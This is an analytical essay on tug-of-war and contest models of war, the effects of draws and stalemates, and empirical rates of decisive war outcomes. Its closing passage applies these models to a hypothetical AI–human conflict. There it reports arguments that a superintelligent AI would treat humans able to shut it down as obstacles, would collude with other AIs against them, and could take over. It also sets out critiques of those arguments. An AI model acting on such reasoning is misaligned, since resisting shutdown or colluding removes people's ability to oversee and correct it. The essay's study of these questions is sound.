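In a tug-of-war, where a side wins by building up a large enough lead in battles, the length of the war depends on how evenly matched the sides are and on whether a lead, once won, lasts. Deng and colleagues (2026) compare the ordinary tug-of-war with two contests in which it does not. In one, random events sometimes return the front to its starting point. In the other, a side has to win a number of battles in a row, so a single defeat wipes out its progress. If we hold the chances in each battle fixed, the average number of battles before someone wins is:

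| What a side needs to win the war | Equal sides | A wins 75% of battles |
|---|---|---|
| A lead of ten battles | 100 | 20 |
| A lead of ten battles, with a 20% chance of a reset after each battle | 2,044 | 143 |
| Ten victories in a row | 1,023 | 67 |

Anything that regularly erases the leader's gains can therefore make a war last far longer. Such a reset could be a mutiny, a change of government or a new weapon that makes the old front irrelevant. Even so, a side that wins three quarters of the battles finishes all three contests much sooner than equal sides would.

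Deng and colleagues let the sides choose how hard to fight, which makes an ordinary tug-of-war shorter than the table implies. Each victory raises the next battle's value to the leader relative to its value to the rival. The side that is behind fights less, so the leader wins more easily. Once the lead is large enough, the leader is almost certain to win the war, even if the finish is still far away. A balanced front is unstable in this model because a few lucky victories can start a collapse.

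Resets remove much of this effect, since the side that is behind has good reason to wait for the next one. In a contest that requires many victories in a row, a side that has won the last few battles has barely more than an even chance of winning overall. Deng and colleagues apply the same idea to markets where technology keeps changing, and cite Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster as firms that lost their lead through such a change. Under these conditions, a rivalry can stay undecided for a long time even though one side is clearly ahead at almost every moment.

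### A front on which both sides stop fighting

The other way a tug-of-war can last is if both sides give up on the next battle, as in the draw equilibrium of Agastya and McAfee. Whether they do depends on the stakes, the cost of effort and how heavily they discount the future.

Write γ for the amount of discounting along the whole line. Even a side that wins every battle on the way values a victory at the far end at only e^(−γ) of its full worth. Let λ be the fraction of the line that A still has to cross. If battles are many and steps are small, A pushes on only while

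value of victory to A > cost of defeat to B × (1 + 2γλ)

with each side's stakes measured against its own cost of effort. B's cost of defeat matters because it determines how hard B resists, and A has to overcome that resistance at every step. The further A has to go, the more this costs. The same rule applies to B in the other direction. If there is a stretch where neither side's condition holds, the front can stop there for good.

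For example, suppose that each side's gain from victory is twice its rival's loss from defeat, and that γ = 2. Each side pushes only if it is less than a quarter of the line from victory, so neither pushes in the middle half, the dead zone. Inside the dead zone, the slightest effort would move the front, but a step forward gains nothing because more of the zone lies ahead. At the edge of the zone, the side in danger of losing is more likely to win the next battle. Agastya and McAfee describe this as a last-ditch attempt to force a draw.

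The stakes do not always determine the outcome. In this example there may be a second equilibrium, in which both sides fight everywhere until one wins, even though in the middle of the line both would be better off stopping. The sides can end up in this equilibrium if they start out expecting a fight to the finish. The dead zone is the sole outcome only when γ exceeds 3.

A capability gap can remove the dead zone. A lower cost of effort has the same effect on A as a larger stake, making A willing to push from further away. In the example with γ = 2, the dead zone disappears once A's cost of effort is below about 38% of B's, and with γ = 4, once it is below about 21%. But a larger stake for B works against this. If A's cost of effort falls to a tenth and defeat is also ten times worse for B than before, A is still unwilling to push from more than a quarter of the line away. Agastya and McAfee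 use this to explain colonial wars, in which a great power fights a country that stands to lose everything.

Agastya and McAfee's other examples are the long truces of the Hundred Years War, the Cold War's "peaceful coexistence", and Switzerland, which would gain little from beating a neighbour and whose terrain and well-armed population make it hard to invade. If victory is worth nothing to either side, as under mutually assured destruction, no position on the line is worth fighting over. They also expect the dead zone to shrink when new weapons lower the cost of fighting for both sides. In their basic formula, however, cutting both sides' costs by the same proportion leaves the dead zone unchanged. The claim probably holds in an extended version of the model where moving the front takes some minimum effort.

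The dead zone also depends on other assumptions. *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2005) assumes instead that a coin toss moves the front when efforts are equal, and that losing is no worse than never finishing. The sides then make an effort in at most two neighbouring positions, the "tipping states", and the front cannot come to rest. A frozen front thus requires that the front stay still when neither side makes an effort, an assumption that fits trench warfare better than competition for market share.

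A lasting stalemate also requires that whoever decides to fight a battle must supply the effort for the ones that follow. *Eternal Peace in the Tug-of-War?* (Häfner and Konrad, 2016) replaces the two players with teams and gives each position on the line its own pair of opponents. The peaceful outcome disappears because a member who wins a battle leaves the later effort to teammates. Similarly, a local commander who answers for only one sector has a reason to attack on a quiet front that a general staff, which must supply the whole war, may leave alone.

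## How the chance and value of a draw change what the sides do

Many of the calculations so far treated the two sides' strengths as fixed. In practice, each side decides whether to enter a contest and how much to spend on it. Both decisions depend on how likely a draw is and what it is worth.

Let the draw value d be what a draw is worth to a side when a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. If we measure effort in the same units,

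A's payoff = A's chance of winning + d × chance of a draw − A's effort

An equilibrium is a pair of efforts at which neither side would gain by changing its own effort alone. From here on, m is 1 unless noted, so a side's strength equals its effort.

### Two equal sides

In the ratio form, each of two equal sides spends a quarter of the prize's value. At that level, spending a little more raises a side's expected winnings by the extra amount spent.

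Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak solved the same problem for the several-fronts formula and found that each side spends k / 2^(k+1) of the prize. This amount does not depend on the value of a draw, because a draw is most likely when the two sides spend equally, and a slight change in one side's effort from that point hardly changes the chance of a draw. On two fronts, if A spends 10% more than B, its chance of winning rises from 25% to 27.4%, but the chance of a draw falls only from 50% to 49.9%.

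The possibility of a draw can make both sides try harder. A side's chance of winning is its share of the contested resource raised to the power k. Near an even split, an extra percentage point of share adds k / 2^(k−1) points to that chance, which is 1.06 points at k = 1.44, one point at k = 2 and 0.75 at k = 3. Effort therefore peaks at k = 1.44, where each side spends 26.5% of the prize. If a draw is worth nothing, each side's average payoff at that k is 0.10, compared with 0.25 when draws are impossible, mainly because each side wins only 37% of the time instead of half. On two fronts the average payoff is zero.

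The increase peaks at just 6% and occurs only with two contestants. With three or more, draws always lower effort in this model. With three fronts, the equilibrium also requires a draw to be worth more than a twelfth of a win; otherwise, each side would do better to drop out.

With a victory margin, the draw value again makes no difference between equals, but draws always reduce effort, to c / (1 + c)² of the prize. With a termination constant, the draw value does matter:

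| Formula | Each side's effort, d = 0 | Each side's effort, d = 0.5 | Chance of a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, no draws | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Several fronts, k = 1.44 | 26.5% | 26.5% | 26% |
| Two fronts | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50% |
| Victory margin, c = 3 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 50% |
| Termination constant, s = 0.25 | 21.7% | 12.5% | 37%, then 50% |

Under the termination constant, effort by either side makes a draw less likely, so a side that values draws has a reason to hold back. Effort falls even when a draw is worth nothing, because the outside event decides some contests and effort makes less difference to the result. Jia (2012) and Deng and others (2018) both found that draws lower the effort of equal sides under this formula, and Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak contrast their own result with these findings. The 2018 paper also found that if one side values the prize much more than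 the other, draws can raise the winner's effort, though not total effort.

### When a stalemate destroys the prize

A variant of the termination-constant model gives the opposite result. In *War, Stalemate, and Military Spending*, Caruso and Xiang consider two states that each divide their resources between arms and ordinary goods. The winner of a war takes all the remaining goods. In a stalemate, each state gets only a small fraction of them, because a disputed mine in a war zone produces little and trade does not resume.

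Suppose the two states have 10 units of resources between them. If stalemate is impossible, each spends 2.5 on arms. If stalemate is possible (with s = 1) and leaves both with nothing, each spends 2.68. But if each state keeps half of the remaining goods in a stalemate, spending falls to 2.25 each. In this example, the possibility of stalemate raises spending only if each side would keep less than about 23% of the remaining goods.

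Caruso and Xiang attribute the increase to the states' wish to avoid a stalemate, which more arms make less likely. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a worthless draw lowers effort in the table above. Here, unlike in the table, the arms come out of the goods that the winner will take, so a side bears the cost of its arms only to the extent that it wins. Goel and Goyal mention a related finding that draws can raise total effort if only the winner bears the cost of its effort.

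Caruso and Xiang also tested their prediction on all states from 1886 to 1989. Stalemate was associated with higher military spending after they controlled for rivalries, alliances and types of government. Their example is the Turkish invasion of Cyprus in 1974, which ended in stalemate. In 1975 Greek arms imports rose by 118% and Turkish arms imports by 39%. The example fits the model only loosely, because states in the model arm before they know how the war will end, and the invasion itself gave both countries reasons to buy weapons.

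### Unequal sides

When one side cannot afford the effort it would like to make, a more valuable draw lowers total effort even on several fronts. Suppose there are two fronts and B can spend at most 0.1, although it would spend 0.25 if it could. B always spends its limit, and A chooses its best reply:

| Draw value d | A's effort | A wins | Draw | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.237 | 49% | 42% | 9% |
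| 1/2 | 0.216 | 47% | 43% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.186 | 42% | 45% | 12% |

When draws become more valuable, both sides want to make them more likely by narrowing the gap between their efforts. B has nothing left to spend, but A can narrow the gap by spending less, which also saves it effort.

Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak apply this to soccer. Until the 1980s a win was usually worth two points and a draw one, and leagues then gradually moved to three points for a win. That lowered d from 1/2 to 1/3, which in the example raises the richer team's effort by about a tenth. They suggest this effect may explain the change, whose supporters hoped it would make matches more competitive.

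A draw may also be worth more to one side than to the other. Goel and Goyal study contests in which a rule set in advance gives the prize to one side whenever the result is a draw. Suppose that A values the prize three times as much as B, and that the victory margin is 2. With B's value for the prize as the unit, the efforts are:

| Rule | A's effort | B's effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draws (c = 1) | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
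| Draws go to B | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Draws go to A | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

Because A is ahead, more effort by A mainly turns draws into wins, and more effort by B mainly turns defeats into draws. If B keeps the prize in a draw, as a defender often does, both sides have reason to make that extra effort. If A gets the prize in a draw, neither side has much reason to, since a draw is as good as a win for A and no better than defeat for B.

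If both sides value the prize equally, however, the rule makes no difference to effort. At a margin of 2, each side spends 0.22, even though one must win outright and the other needs only a draw. The side that needs only a draw keeps the prize two times out of three.

### When the greater effort always wins

In an all-pay contest, the side that makes the greater effort always wins, and both sides use up their effort whether they win or lose. If one side knew how much effort the other would make, it could make slightly more and win, or make none, so in equilibrium both sides have to be unpredictable.

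*Contests with Ties* (Cohen and Sela, 2007) restricts efforts to whole numbers, so the two sides can choose the same effort and draw. If the prize is worth 10 and a draw gives each side less than half of it, the only symmetric equilibrium is for both to choose each effort from 0 to 9 with equal probability. A side that spends 3 then has a 30% chance of winning, which is worth the 3 it spent, and a 10% chance of a draw. The chance of a draw is the same at every effort from 0 to 9, so the draw prize adds the same amount to the expected payoff from each and doesn't affect the sides' choices.

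If a draw gives each side exactly half the prize, there is no longer a single equilibrium. For instance, both sides may choose only even numbers or only odd ones, and average effort can be anything from 4 to 5. If the sides value the prize differently and a draw gives each less than half, Cohen and Sela find that no equilibrium contains a draw.

Draws matter more if a side has to win by a sizeable gap. In *All-Pay Auctions with Ties*, Gelder, Kovenock and Roberson (2016) let the sides choose any level of effort and count the result as a draw unless one outspends the other by more than a fixed amount. If that amount is at least 1 − d, the extra value of a win over a draw, neither side makes any effort, because turning a draw into a win would cost a side at least as much as it would gain.

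With a smaller gap, the sides randomise between trying to draw and trying to win. Suppose the prize is 100, a draw is worth 40 and the required gap is 33.3. Each side then makes no effort 26% of the time, an effort between 0 and 17.8 for 30% of the time, and an effort between 33.3 and 51.1 for the remaining 44%. Neither side chooses an effort between 17.8 and 33.3, because 17.8 is already enough to draw with a rival making the maximum effort, and anything below 33.3 is too little to beat even a rival that makes none. About 64% of these contests end in a draw, and average effort is 21, compared with 50 if any lead were enough to win.

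Effort can rise or fall as the required gap or the draw value increases. If a draw is worth 70, average effort is about 17 when the required gap is slightly above 21 and about 66 when it is slightly below. A side that makes no effort still has a good chance of a draw at the larger gap, while both sides almost always make an effort of at least 49 at the smaller one. This jump depends on effort alone deciding the result, without luck, so it is unlikely to be as sharp in a war.

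### When a draw leads to another round

If the sides replay a draw, it is worth as much as the next round. In *Repeated Contests with Draws*, Franke and Metzger (2023) study this case with the termination-constant formula and find that the result depends on whether the sides choose their effort round by round or must commit to it in advance.

Suppose the prize is worth 1, s is 0.2, and the number of rounds is unlimited. If two equal sides choose their spending round by round, each spends 0.2 per round, and a third of the rounds end in a draw. The next round is worth 0.2 to each side, so d is 0.2. One side eventually wins, and on average the two sides together spend 0.6, more than the 0.5 they would spend if draws were impossible.

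If the sides must commit to their whole plan at the start, and use up the effort planned for later rounds even if the contest ends sooner, they put most of their effort into the beginning. In the same example, each side's effort is 0.2 in the first round, 0.033 in the second and 0.013 in the third. As effort shrinks, draws become nearly certain, and the chance that nobody ever wins is 20%. In general, it is s divided by the value of the prize.

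If a deadline means somebody must win in the last round, sides that commit in advance spend 0.15 in the first round, 0.1 in the last and nothing in between. Their total is the same as in a single contest without draws. A long quiet period in the middle of a war may therefore mean that both sides are saving their resources for the end, and is weak evidence that either has given up.

### Settling instead of fighting

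The sides can also avoid the contest by agreeing on a division. The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard version of this argument in 1995. Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB. A will accept any share above p − cA, and B will concede any share below p + cB. If p is 0.75 and each side's cost is 0.1, any deal that gives A between 65% and 85% is better for both than war.

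This range is cA + cB wide, so there is always a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon's main explanations for why wars happen anyway were that states have private information about their strength and reasons to bluff, and that they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Some prizes may also be hard to divide.

If a war can end in a draw, A's minimum is its chance of winning plus d times the chance of a draw, minus its cost, and the same goes for B. The range becomes

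width = cA + cB + chance of a draw × (1 − A's draw value − B's draw value)

Suppose that 40% of wars would end in a draw and that A would win three-quarters of the rest:

| What a draw leaves | Shares for A that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|
| No draws | 65% to 85% |
| Half each | 55% to 75% |
| 30% for A, 70% for B | 47% to 67% |
| Nothing for either | 35% to 95% |

A stalemate that divides the prize without destroying any of it moves the range of deals that both sides prefer to war but does not widen it. In this example the range moves towards B, because a draw gives B a larger share than its 25% chance of winning a decided war. A stalemate that destroys the prize makes the range much wider. The wider range also gives the sides more to haggle over, and a side that hopes for 90% may hold out against an offer of 40%.

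A chance of a draw can make a deal possible when both sides are too optimistic. Suppose that A thinks it would win 85% of decided wars, B puts A's chance at 55%, and fighting costs each side the equivalent of 10% of the prize. Without draws, A demands at least 75% of the prize and B offers at most 65%, so they fight. If both expect a 40% chance of a draw that leaves them half each, A will accept 61% and B will offer up to 63%. They still disagree about who is stronger, but that now matters only in the 60% of wars that one side wins.

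This works only if the two sides agree on how likely a stalemate is. Suppose both accept that A would win 75% of decided wars, but A expects no stalemate and B thinks one is 90% likely. A then demands at least 65%, B offers at most 62.5%, and they reach no deal.

The arms that Caruso and Xiang expect states to buy in anticipation of stalemate widen the bargaining range only if they make the war itself more destructive. The states have already paid for the arms by the time they bargain, and cannot recover the money by settling.

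### Needing a draw and needing a win

A side that would accept a draw also chooses different methods from one that needs victory. Suppose a cautious plan wins 20% of the time, draws 60% and loses 20%, while a bold plan wins 40%, draws 10% and loses 50%. If a win is worth 1 and a defeat 0, the cautious plan is better only for a side that values a draw at more than 0.4. A soccer team that needs only a draw to qualify keeps its defenders back, while one that must win sends them forward.

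A side that is content with a draw can become more likely to lose because it tries less hard. Suppose the termination constant s is 0.25 and a draw is worth 0.9 to B and nothing to A. In equilibrium A spends 0.25 and B only 0.02, because B relies on the outside event to stop the contest. B avoids defeat 52% of the time, compared with 68% if draws were worth nothing to either side. It accepts the greater risk because it saves nearly all of its effort.

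The two kinds of side also differ in what they will settle for. If A gets nothing from any share short of the whole, no compromise can satisfy it, so it fights whenever its chance of complete victory is greater than its cost of war. In the example, where that cost is 0.1, A would fight with a 75% chance of victory and would still fight if the possibility of a draw reduced that chance to 45%. Draws would deter it only if they reduced the chance below 10%.

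## How often wars end without a winner

The formulas in the previous sections can produce almost any rate of draws, depending on the values of s, c, k or v, so the rate for wars has to come from the historical record. In *Where Have All the Victories Gone?* (2009), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna found that about 90% of wars up to the end of the Second World War ended in a military victory, compared with 50–60% of wars since then. The decline began after 1945 in wars between states, and later in civil wars.

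Other researchers put the share of victories since 1945 much lower, at 21%, 30% or 35%. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define a war and the end of one.

### What counts as an ending

Most figures for the years since 1946 come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group. The *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (Kreutz, 2021) defines an armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which fighting between two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, kills at least 25 people in a calendar year. This leaves out fights between non-state groups such as drug cartels, which killed around 14,500 people in 2025 (Gunnarsson, 2026, *UCDP*).

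A conflict ends when a year with fewer than 25 deaths follows an active year. Kreutz then assigns one of these outcomes:

- Peace agreement: the main parties accept a deal that settles all or a central part of the dispute.
- Ceasefire: they agree to stop fighting but leave the dispute unresolved.
- Victory, for one side or the other: one side comprehensively defeats or eliminates its opponent, which may capitulate.
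- Low activity: fighting continues but kills fewer than 25 people a year.
- Actor ceases to exist: one of the parties disappears or turns into a different organisation.

Low activity is not the same as a draw. Kreutz notes that a rebel group may go quiet because the government's operations succeeded, which is close to a victory, or because the group is reorganising, fighting other rebels or exploring negotiations. The codebook gives the example of the Algerian group GIA, whose conflict ended in low activity in 2003, although the group carried out occasional attacks for two more years and its remaining members later joined another armed group.

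The last category can include complete victories. India absorbed the state of Hyderabad in 1948, but the dataset does not count this as a victory because Hyderabad no longer existed.

The 25-death threshold can also make one conflict count as several indecisive endings. A feud that kills 30 people in odd-numbered years and 20 in even-numbered years would produce five low-activity endings over ten years, while a war that one side wins produces a single victory. Six such feuds would add as many endings as thirty wars with a winner.

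### The shares

*Civil War Outcomes and a Durable Peace* (2015), from the German Institute of Development and Sustainability, reports that 124 of 357 civil war endings in 99 countries were military victories. For conflicts between states, *How wars end* (2022), a briefing from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, uses the breakdown Kreutz published in 2010. *Peace, Ceasefire, or Stalemate?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, analyses Uppsala data for all conflicts and for those between states.

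| Conflicts | Victory | Other endings |
|---|---|---|
| Between states, 1946–2005 (HCSS) | 21% | 30% ceasefire, 16% peace agreement, 33% other |
| Between states (CSIS) | 30% | 70% |
| Between states, high intensity (CSIS) | at most 46% | 54% ceasefire, peace agreement or low activity |
| Civil wars, 1946–2012 (IDOS) | 35% | 65% |
| All conflicts (CSIS) | at most 34% | 66% some form of compromise or stalemate |

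The two figures for how often conflicts between states end in victory, 21% and 30%, both come from Uppsala data. Later conflicts and revisions to the data may explain part of the gap. The unit of counting may also contribute, because Uppsala publishes one version of the data that lists whole conflicts and another that lists each pair of opponents.

The figure for high-intensity wars, which kill thousands of people a year, is much closer to Fortna's 50–60%. Studies that reach back before 1945 usually rely on the Correlates of War project, which counts only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths and so leaves out border clashes that stop without a result. In these figures, larger wars between states are more likely to have a winner.

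The HCSS coding may also miss some victories. If all of the 33% of endings classed as "other" were victories, victories would make up 54% of the total, and 46% of conflicts between states would still have ended in a ceasefire or a peace agreement. Some wars that end in an agreement also have a loser. The armistice of November 1918 was formally a ceasefire, although Germany had lost the war. So the share of these conflicts that ended without a winner was probably between a little under half and four-fifths.

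The share of conflicts that ended by fading into low activity rose from about 20% in the 1970s to nearly 70% in the 2010s, according to Vision of Humanity's *The rise of endless wars*. Similarly, Panke's *How Wars End* reports that victory was the most common ending until the late 1970s, and that most wars since then have subsided without a victory or an agreement. Part of the rise may come from the threshold of 25 deaths a year, because a growing number of small insurgencies hovering around it would raise the share of low-activity endings without any change in large wars.

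All these shares leave out ongoing wars. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counts 65 active conflicts in 35 countries in 2025, the highest number since 1946. Deadlocked wars stay active longer than wars that one side wins quickly, so figures based on endings tend to understate how common deadlock is.

### Endings that do not hold

Many of these endings were temporary. United Nations University (2017) links the decline in military victories in civil wars to a higher rate of relapse, and reports that 60% of conflicts in the early 2000s started again within five years.

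Wars between states have resumed less often. Uppsala's data for 1946 to 2023 include 72 endings of such wars, and fighting resumed within ten years after 18 of them. It resumed after 15% of the endings with a ceasefire or peace agreement and after 33% of those without one. The second group includes both victories and wars that faded away, so we cannot tell from these figures whether a victory lasts longer than a negotiated draw. They do show that a draw between states can be stable.

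### Why victories became rarer

Several changes around 1945 could have made victories less common in wars between states. Nuclear weapons made it very dangerous to decisively defeat a state that had them or was protected by one that did. The United Nations Charter prohibited conquest, which made it harder for a victor to keep what it had taken.

Neither change explains the later decline in civil war victories well. A government that destroys a rebellion takes no foreign territory and seldom faces a nuclear threat. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union often armed opposite sides, which could keep a losing side fighting. But if that explained the decline, victories should have recovered when the Cold War ended, and Panke finds that agreements then overtook them.

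Fortna attributes the declines to peacekeeping, and the timing fits both. The United Nations sent its first military observers to the Middle East in 1948, and most of its large missions inside countries date from the end of the Cold War or later. Peacekeepers make a draw safer because each side has less reason to fear that the other will use a ceasefire to prepare a surprise attack. In the models, this means a higher draw value d for both sides.

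It is hard to establish how much peacekeeping contributed to draws, because draws also lead to peacekeeping. Peacekeepers usually arrive after the two sides have agreed to stop fighting. The prospect of a mission may persuade both sides to accept a ceasefire, but when they do accept one, researchers cannot observe whether they would have done so without that prospect.

Peacekeeping also cannot explain why so many conflicts now end through low activity. Under Kreutz's rules, such endings have no ceasefire or peace agreement in the last active year or the year after, so peacekeepers usually had nothing to supervise. Vision of Humanity points to growing competition for global influence, which has brought more outside support for warring parties, and to a United States that is less inclined to intervene. The decline in victories therefore probably has more than one cause.

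### What a lead in capability predicts

Political scientists usually measure a state's power with the Composite Index of National Capability. It averages the state's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. The capability ratio is A's score divided by the sum of both states' scores, which is the ratio form with m = 1.

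In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), the political scientists Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel tested how well this ratio predicts the outcome of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The ratio did barely better than guessing.

Stalemate is the most common outcome in their data, and this helps to explain the result. A forecaster who knows nothing about the two states can already do well by giving every dispute a high chance of stalemate. To improve on that, a measure has to identify the disputes that somebody will win. Suppose that half of all disputes are lopsided, and that they end like this:

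| | A wins | Stalemate | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided half | 20% | 77% | 3% |
| Even half | 10% | 83% | 7% |
| All disputes | 15% | 80% | 5% |

A wins almost seven times as often as B in the lopsided half of the disputes, compared with 1.4 times as often in the even half. Stalemate is still the most likely outcome in both halves. Knowing which half a dispute belongs to reduces forecasting error by only about 2% on a standard measure, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A capability lead can therefore help a lot in predicting which side wins, if either does, but be almost useless for predicting whether there will be a winner.

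Carroll and Kenkel then trained statistical and machine-learning models on the same six components and combined them into a single score, which gives separate probabilities for a win by A, a win by B and a stalemate. The score predicted outcomes about ten times as well as the capability ratio did.

Since the inputs were the same, the ratio must lose useful information. It leaves out the absolute size of the two sides, which determines the chance of a draw in the formula with the termination constant. It also leaves out the mix of resources, so a state with many soldiers and little steel can have the same index as one with few soldiers and a lot of steel, although they would fight very different wars. The combined score can't be used to tell which of these matters more, because it blends many models and has no simple formula. The ratio barely improved on guessing, so even an improvement ten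 times as large leaves most of the uncertainty.

### How the odds change during a war

The likely outcome also depends on how long the war has lasted. *The Declining Advantages of Democracy* (Bennett and Stam, 1998) models wars between states from 1816 to 1990 and lets the effect of each factor change as a war goes on. In short wars, democracies were more likely to win than their autocratic opponents. After about 18 months the advantage passed to the autocracies, because democracies became far more likely to quit and more willing to accept a draw or a defeat. The effects of military-industrial capacity and military strategy also changed over time.

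One plausible reason is that public support for a war falls as casualties mount, which matters more to a government that faces elections. In the terms used earlier, a draw becomes more valuable to a democracy as the war continues, relative to the losses from fighting on. A forecast that uses one value of R and one value of d for the whole war leaves out this change.

The pattern may also reflect which wars are still being fought after 18 months. Suppose democracies enter 100 wars, 80 easy and 20 hard, and win 90% of the easy wars and 10% of the hard ones within 18 months. If the others all continue, 26 wars are left, 18 of them hard. The democracies' prospects would then look much worse after 18 months even if their willingness to fight had not changed.

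CSIS's *How Does It End?* reports that 26% of wars between states since 1946 ended in less than 30 days and another 25% in less than a year. The wars that ended in less than 30 days lasted eight days on average, and 44% of them ended in a ceasefire or peace agreement. Of the wars that lasted between a month and a year, only 24% ended in a ceasefire. The difference may arise because outsiders often step in early, or because many of the shortest wars were clashes that neither side had meant to continue.

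### Which conflicts enter the record

The wars that states avoid are often the ones that would have been most one-sided. In March 1939 Germany occupied what remained of the Czech lands without a war, because the Czechoslovak president gave in to the threat of one. Counts of military victories leave out complete takeovers like this one.

The share of wars that end in a draw can rise a lot when weaker sides give in without fighting. Suppose there are 100 rivalries, half between equals and half with R = 100, and that a side needs a victory margin of c = 3 to win. If all of them lead to war, 26% end in a draw. If the weaker side gives in without fighting in 40 of the 50 unequal rivalries, 60 wars remain and 42% of them end in a draw. Capability has the same effect in both cases, but the wars in the second case make a large lead look less useful than it is.

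This selection also affects the test of the capability ratio. A state that looks weak on paper and fights anyway probably has an advantage that the index leaves out, such as an ally, difficult terrain or a greater willingness to suffer. The ratio would predict outcomes better if states were matched at random.

Selection can also add one-sided wars to the record, since strong states sometimes attack weak ones because they expect a quick victory. Some of the early success of democracies in Bennett and Stam's data may come from elected governments choosing wars they expect to win. It is unclear which effect is larger across the record, but when states give in without a fight, the record loses the cases in which one side was overwhelmingly stronger.

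Many of the militarised disputes that Carroll and Kenkel studied are also minor. A navy may seize a fishing boat, or border guards may exchange fire, without either government trying to defeat the other. "Stalemate" here often means that nothing changed, which is weak evidence of what would have happened if both sides had fought in earnest. *MICendings codebook* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) documents a separate dataset on how confrontations between states ended from 1816 to 2014, which researchers could use to check the older coding.

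Outside powers stop some wars that one side would otherwise have won. CSIS puts ceasefires at 31% of the endings of high-intensity wars between states. If outsiders had imposed all of these ceasefires, and those wars would otherwise have ended in the same proportions as the rest, the share of victories would rise from at most 46% to at most 67%. At least a third of the wars would still have had no formal victor, even under this extreme assumption, which ignores the many sides that agree to a ceasefire because they are exhausted.

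Limited aims reduce the number of victories in another way. In the autumn of 1950, American-led troops tried to unify Korea by force. After China entered the war, the United States decided that victory was not worth the risk of a much larger conflict and accepted an armistice line near the original border. The draw reflected how much the United States was willing to spend and risk, as well as what its army could do. A government that believed its survival was at stake might have accepted that risk.

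The 90% rate of victory before 1945 also needs correcting, because it overstates how often wars had decisive results. Many of those wars were fought over a province or a throne, and the loser kept its state and its army. France lost to Prussia in 1871, gave up Alsace and part of Lorraine, and fought Germany again in 1914.

Even after these corrections, large wars between states since 1945 have still often ended without a winner, probably at least a third of the time. A capability lead is also still a poor guide to whether a war will have a winner, although the records almost certainly understate how much an overwhelming lead matters.

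The average rate of draws should not be applied to a war in which one side wants everything, the kind of conflict most relevant to AI takeover. In the Second World War, the Allies demanded unconditional surrender, no outside power was strong enough to impose a ceasefire, and both Germany and Japan were completely defeated. In 2009 the government of Sri Lanka destroyed the Tamil Tigers after a civil war of about 26 years, despite foreign calls for a truce. But sides with sweeping aims sometimes fail. In the war of 1980 to 1988, Iraq and Iran each hoped at some stage to bring down the other's government, but neither succeeded, and the border ended up roughly where it had started. Such wars are too few and too varied to give a reliable percentage.

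## Whether either side could finish the other in an AI–human conflict

A conflict between AI systems and humans can end decisively only if at least one side can finish the other, meaning it can leave the other unable to contest the outcome and still keep what it has won. No such conflict has been fought, so the evidence consists of arguments, a few technical studies and some incidents in which AI systems got out of their operators' control. Whether humans could finish AI systems and whether AI systems could finish humans are separate questions, because an AI that humans cannot delete may still be unable to defeat them.

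### The argument that a large enough lead decides everything

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humans would have no chance against an artificial superintelligence, an AI that outperforms every human at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of such systems, and Soares is its president. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes their comparison of humanity to an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern army.

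One premise of their argument is that the AI's lead will be huge, which in the models means a very large ratio of raw capabilities. MIRI argues in *The Problem* that nothing will hold AI progress at the human level. In about a year, computers went from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the strongest, and transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. A commenter on the forum version objected that the argument assumes a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. If the rise takes years, humans can act while the lead is still modest.

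Another premise is that superior intelligence produces superior technology and weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to learn so much from simulations and existing data that it needs few experiments. This amounts to assuming a high decisiveness exponent m. If an AI is a thousand times as capable as its opponents, its strength ratio R is a million when m = 2 but about 2 when m = 0.1.

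They also expect a superintelligence to find strategies that no human can anticipate. If they are right, humans can't be sure of holding any situation, and the AI's chance of winning no longer has a ceiling below 1. Whether humans can hold some situations matters more than the exact size of the AI's lead. At R = 10,000, an AI that needs a victory margin of c = 3 fails about three times in 10,000. But if humans can hold a tenth of all situations, the AI fails at least a tenth of the time, however large R becomes.

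The remaining premises concern whether anything would stop the conflict early. MIRI argues that an AI with almost any goal would treat humans who could shut it down or change its goal as obstacles. A draw would leave those humans in place, so the AI would assign it a low value d. There would be no neutral great power to impose a ceasefire. Only other AI systems could, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to collude with each other because humans would not know how to steer any of them well enough.

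Kraus doubts that the AIs would all collude. There could be billions of capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence exists, and humans may be able to prevent widespread collusion even if they align these agents imperfectly, that is, give them roughly the goals their developers intended. R compares the two coalitions, not the two species, so if half of the world's AI capability stays on the human side, R is close to 1, whatever the gap between one AI and one person. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a critic of this hope describes it as a numbers game between aligned and rogue AIs, and adds that their fighting might rip the Earth apart. Under the margin formula, a conflict is most likely to have no winner when R = 1, but it could still ruin everyone.

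### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the premise that capability turns into power by itself. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which they regard as normal technologies even though both transformed societies. Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, attributes the disagreement to different assumptions about power. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable model will be more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation determine how much power it gets.

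We can express part of this view as a low m. Take an AI that is a thousand times as capable as its human opponents, with a victory margin of 3:

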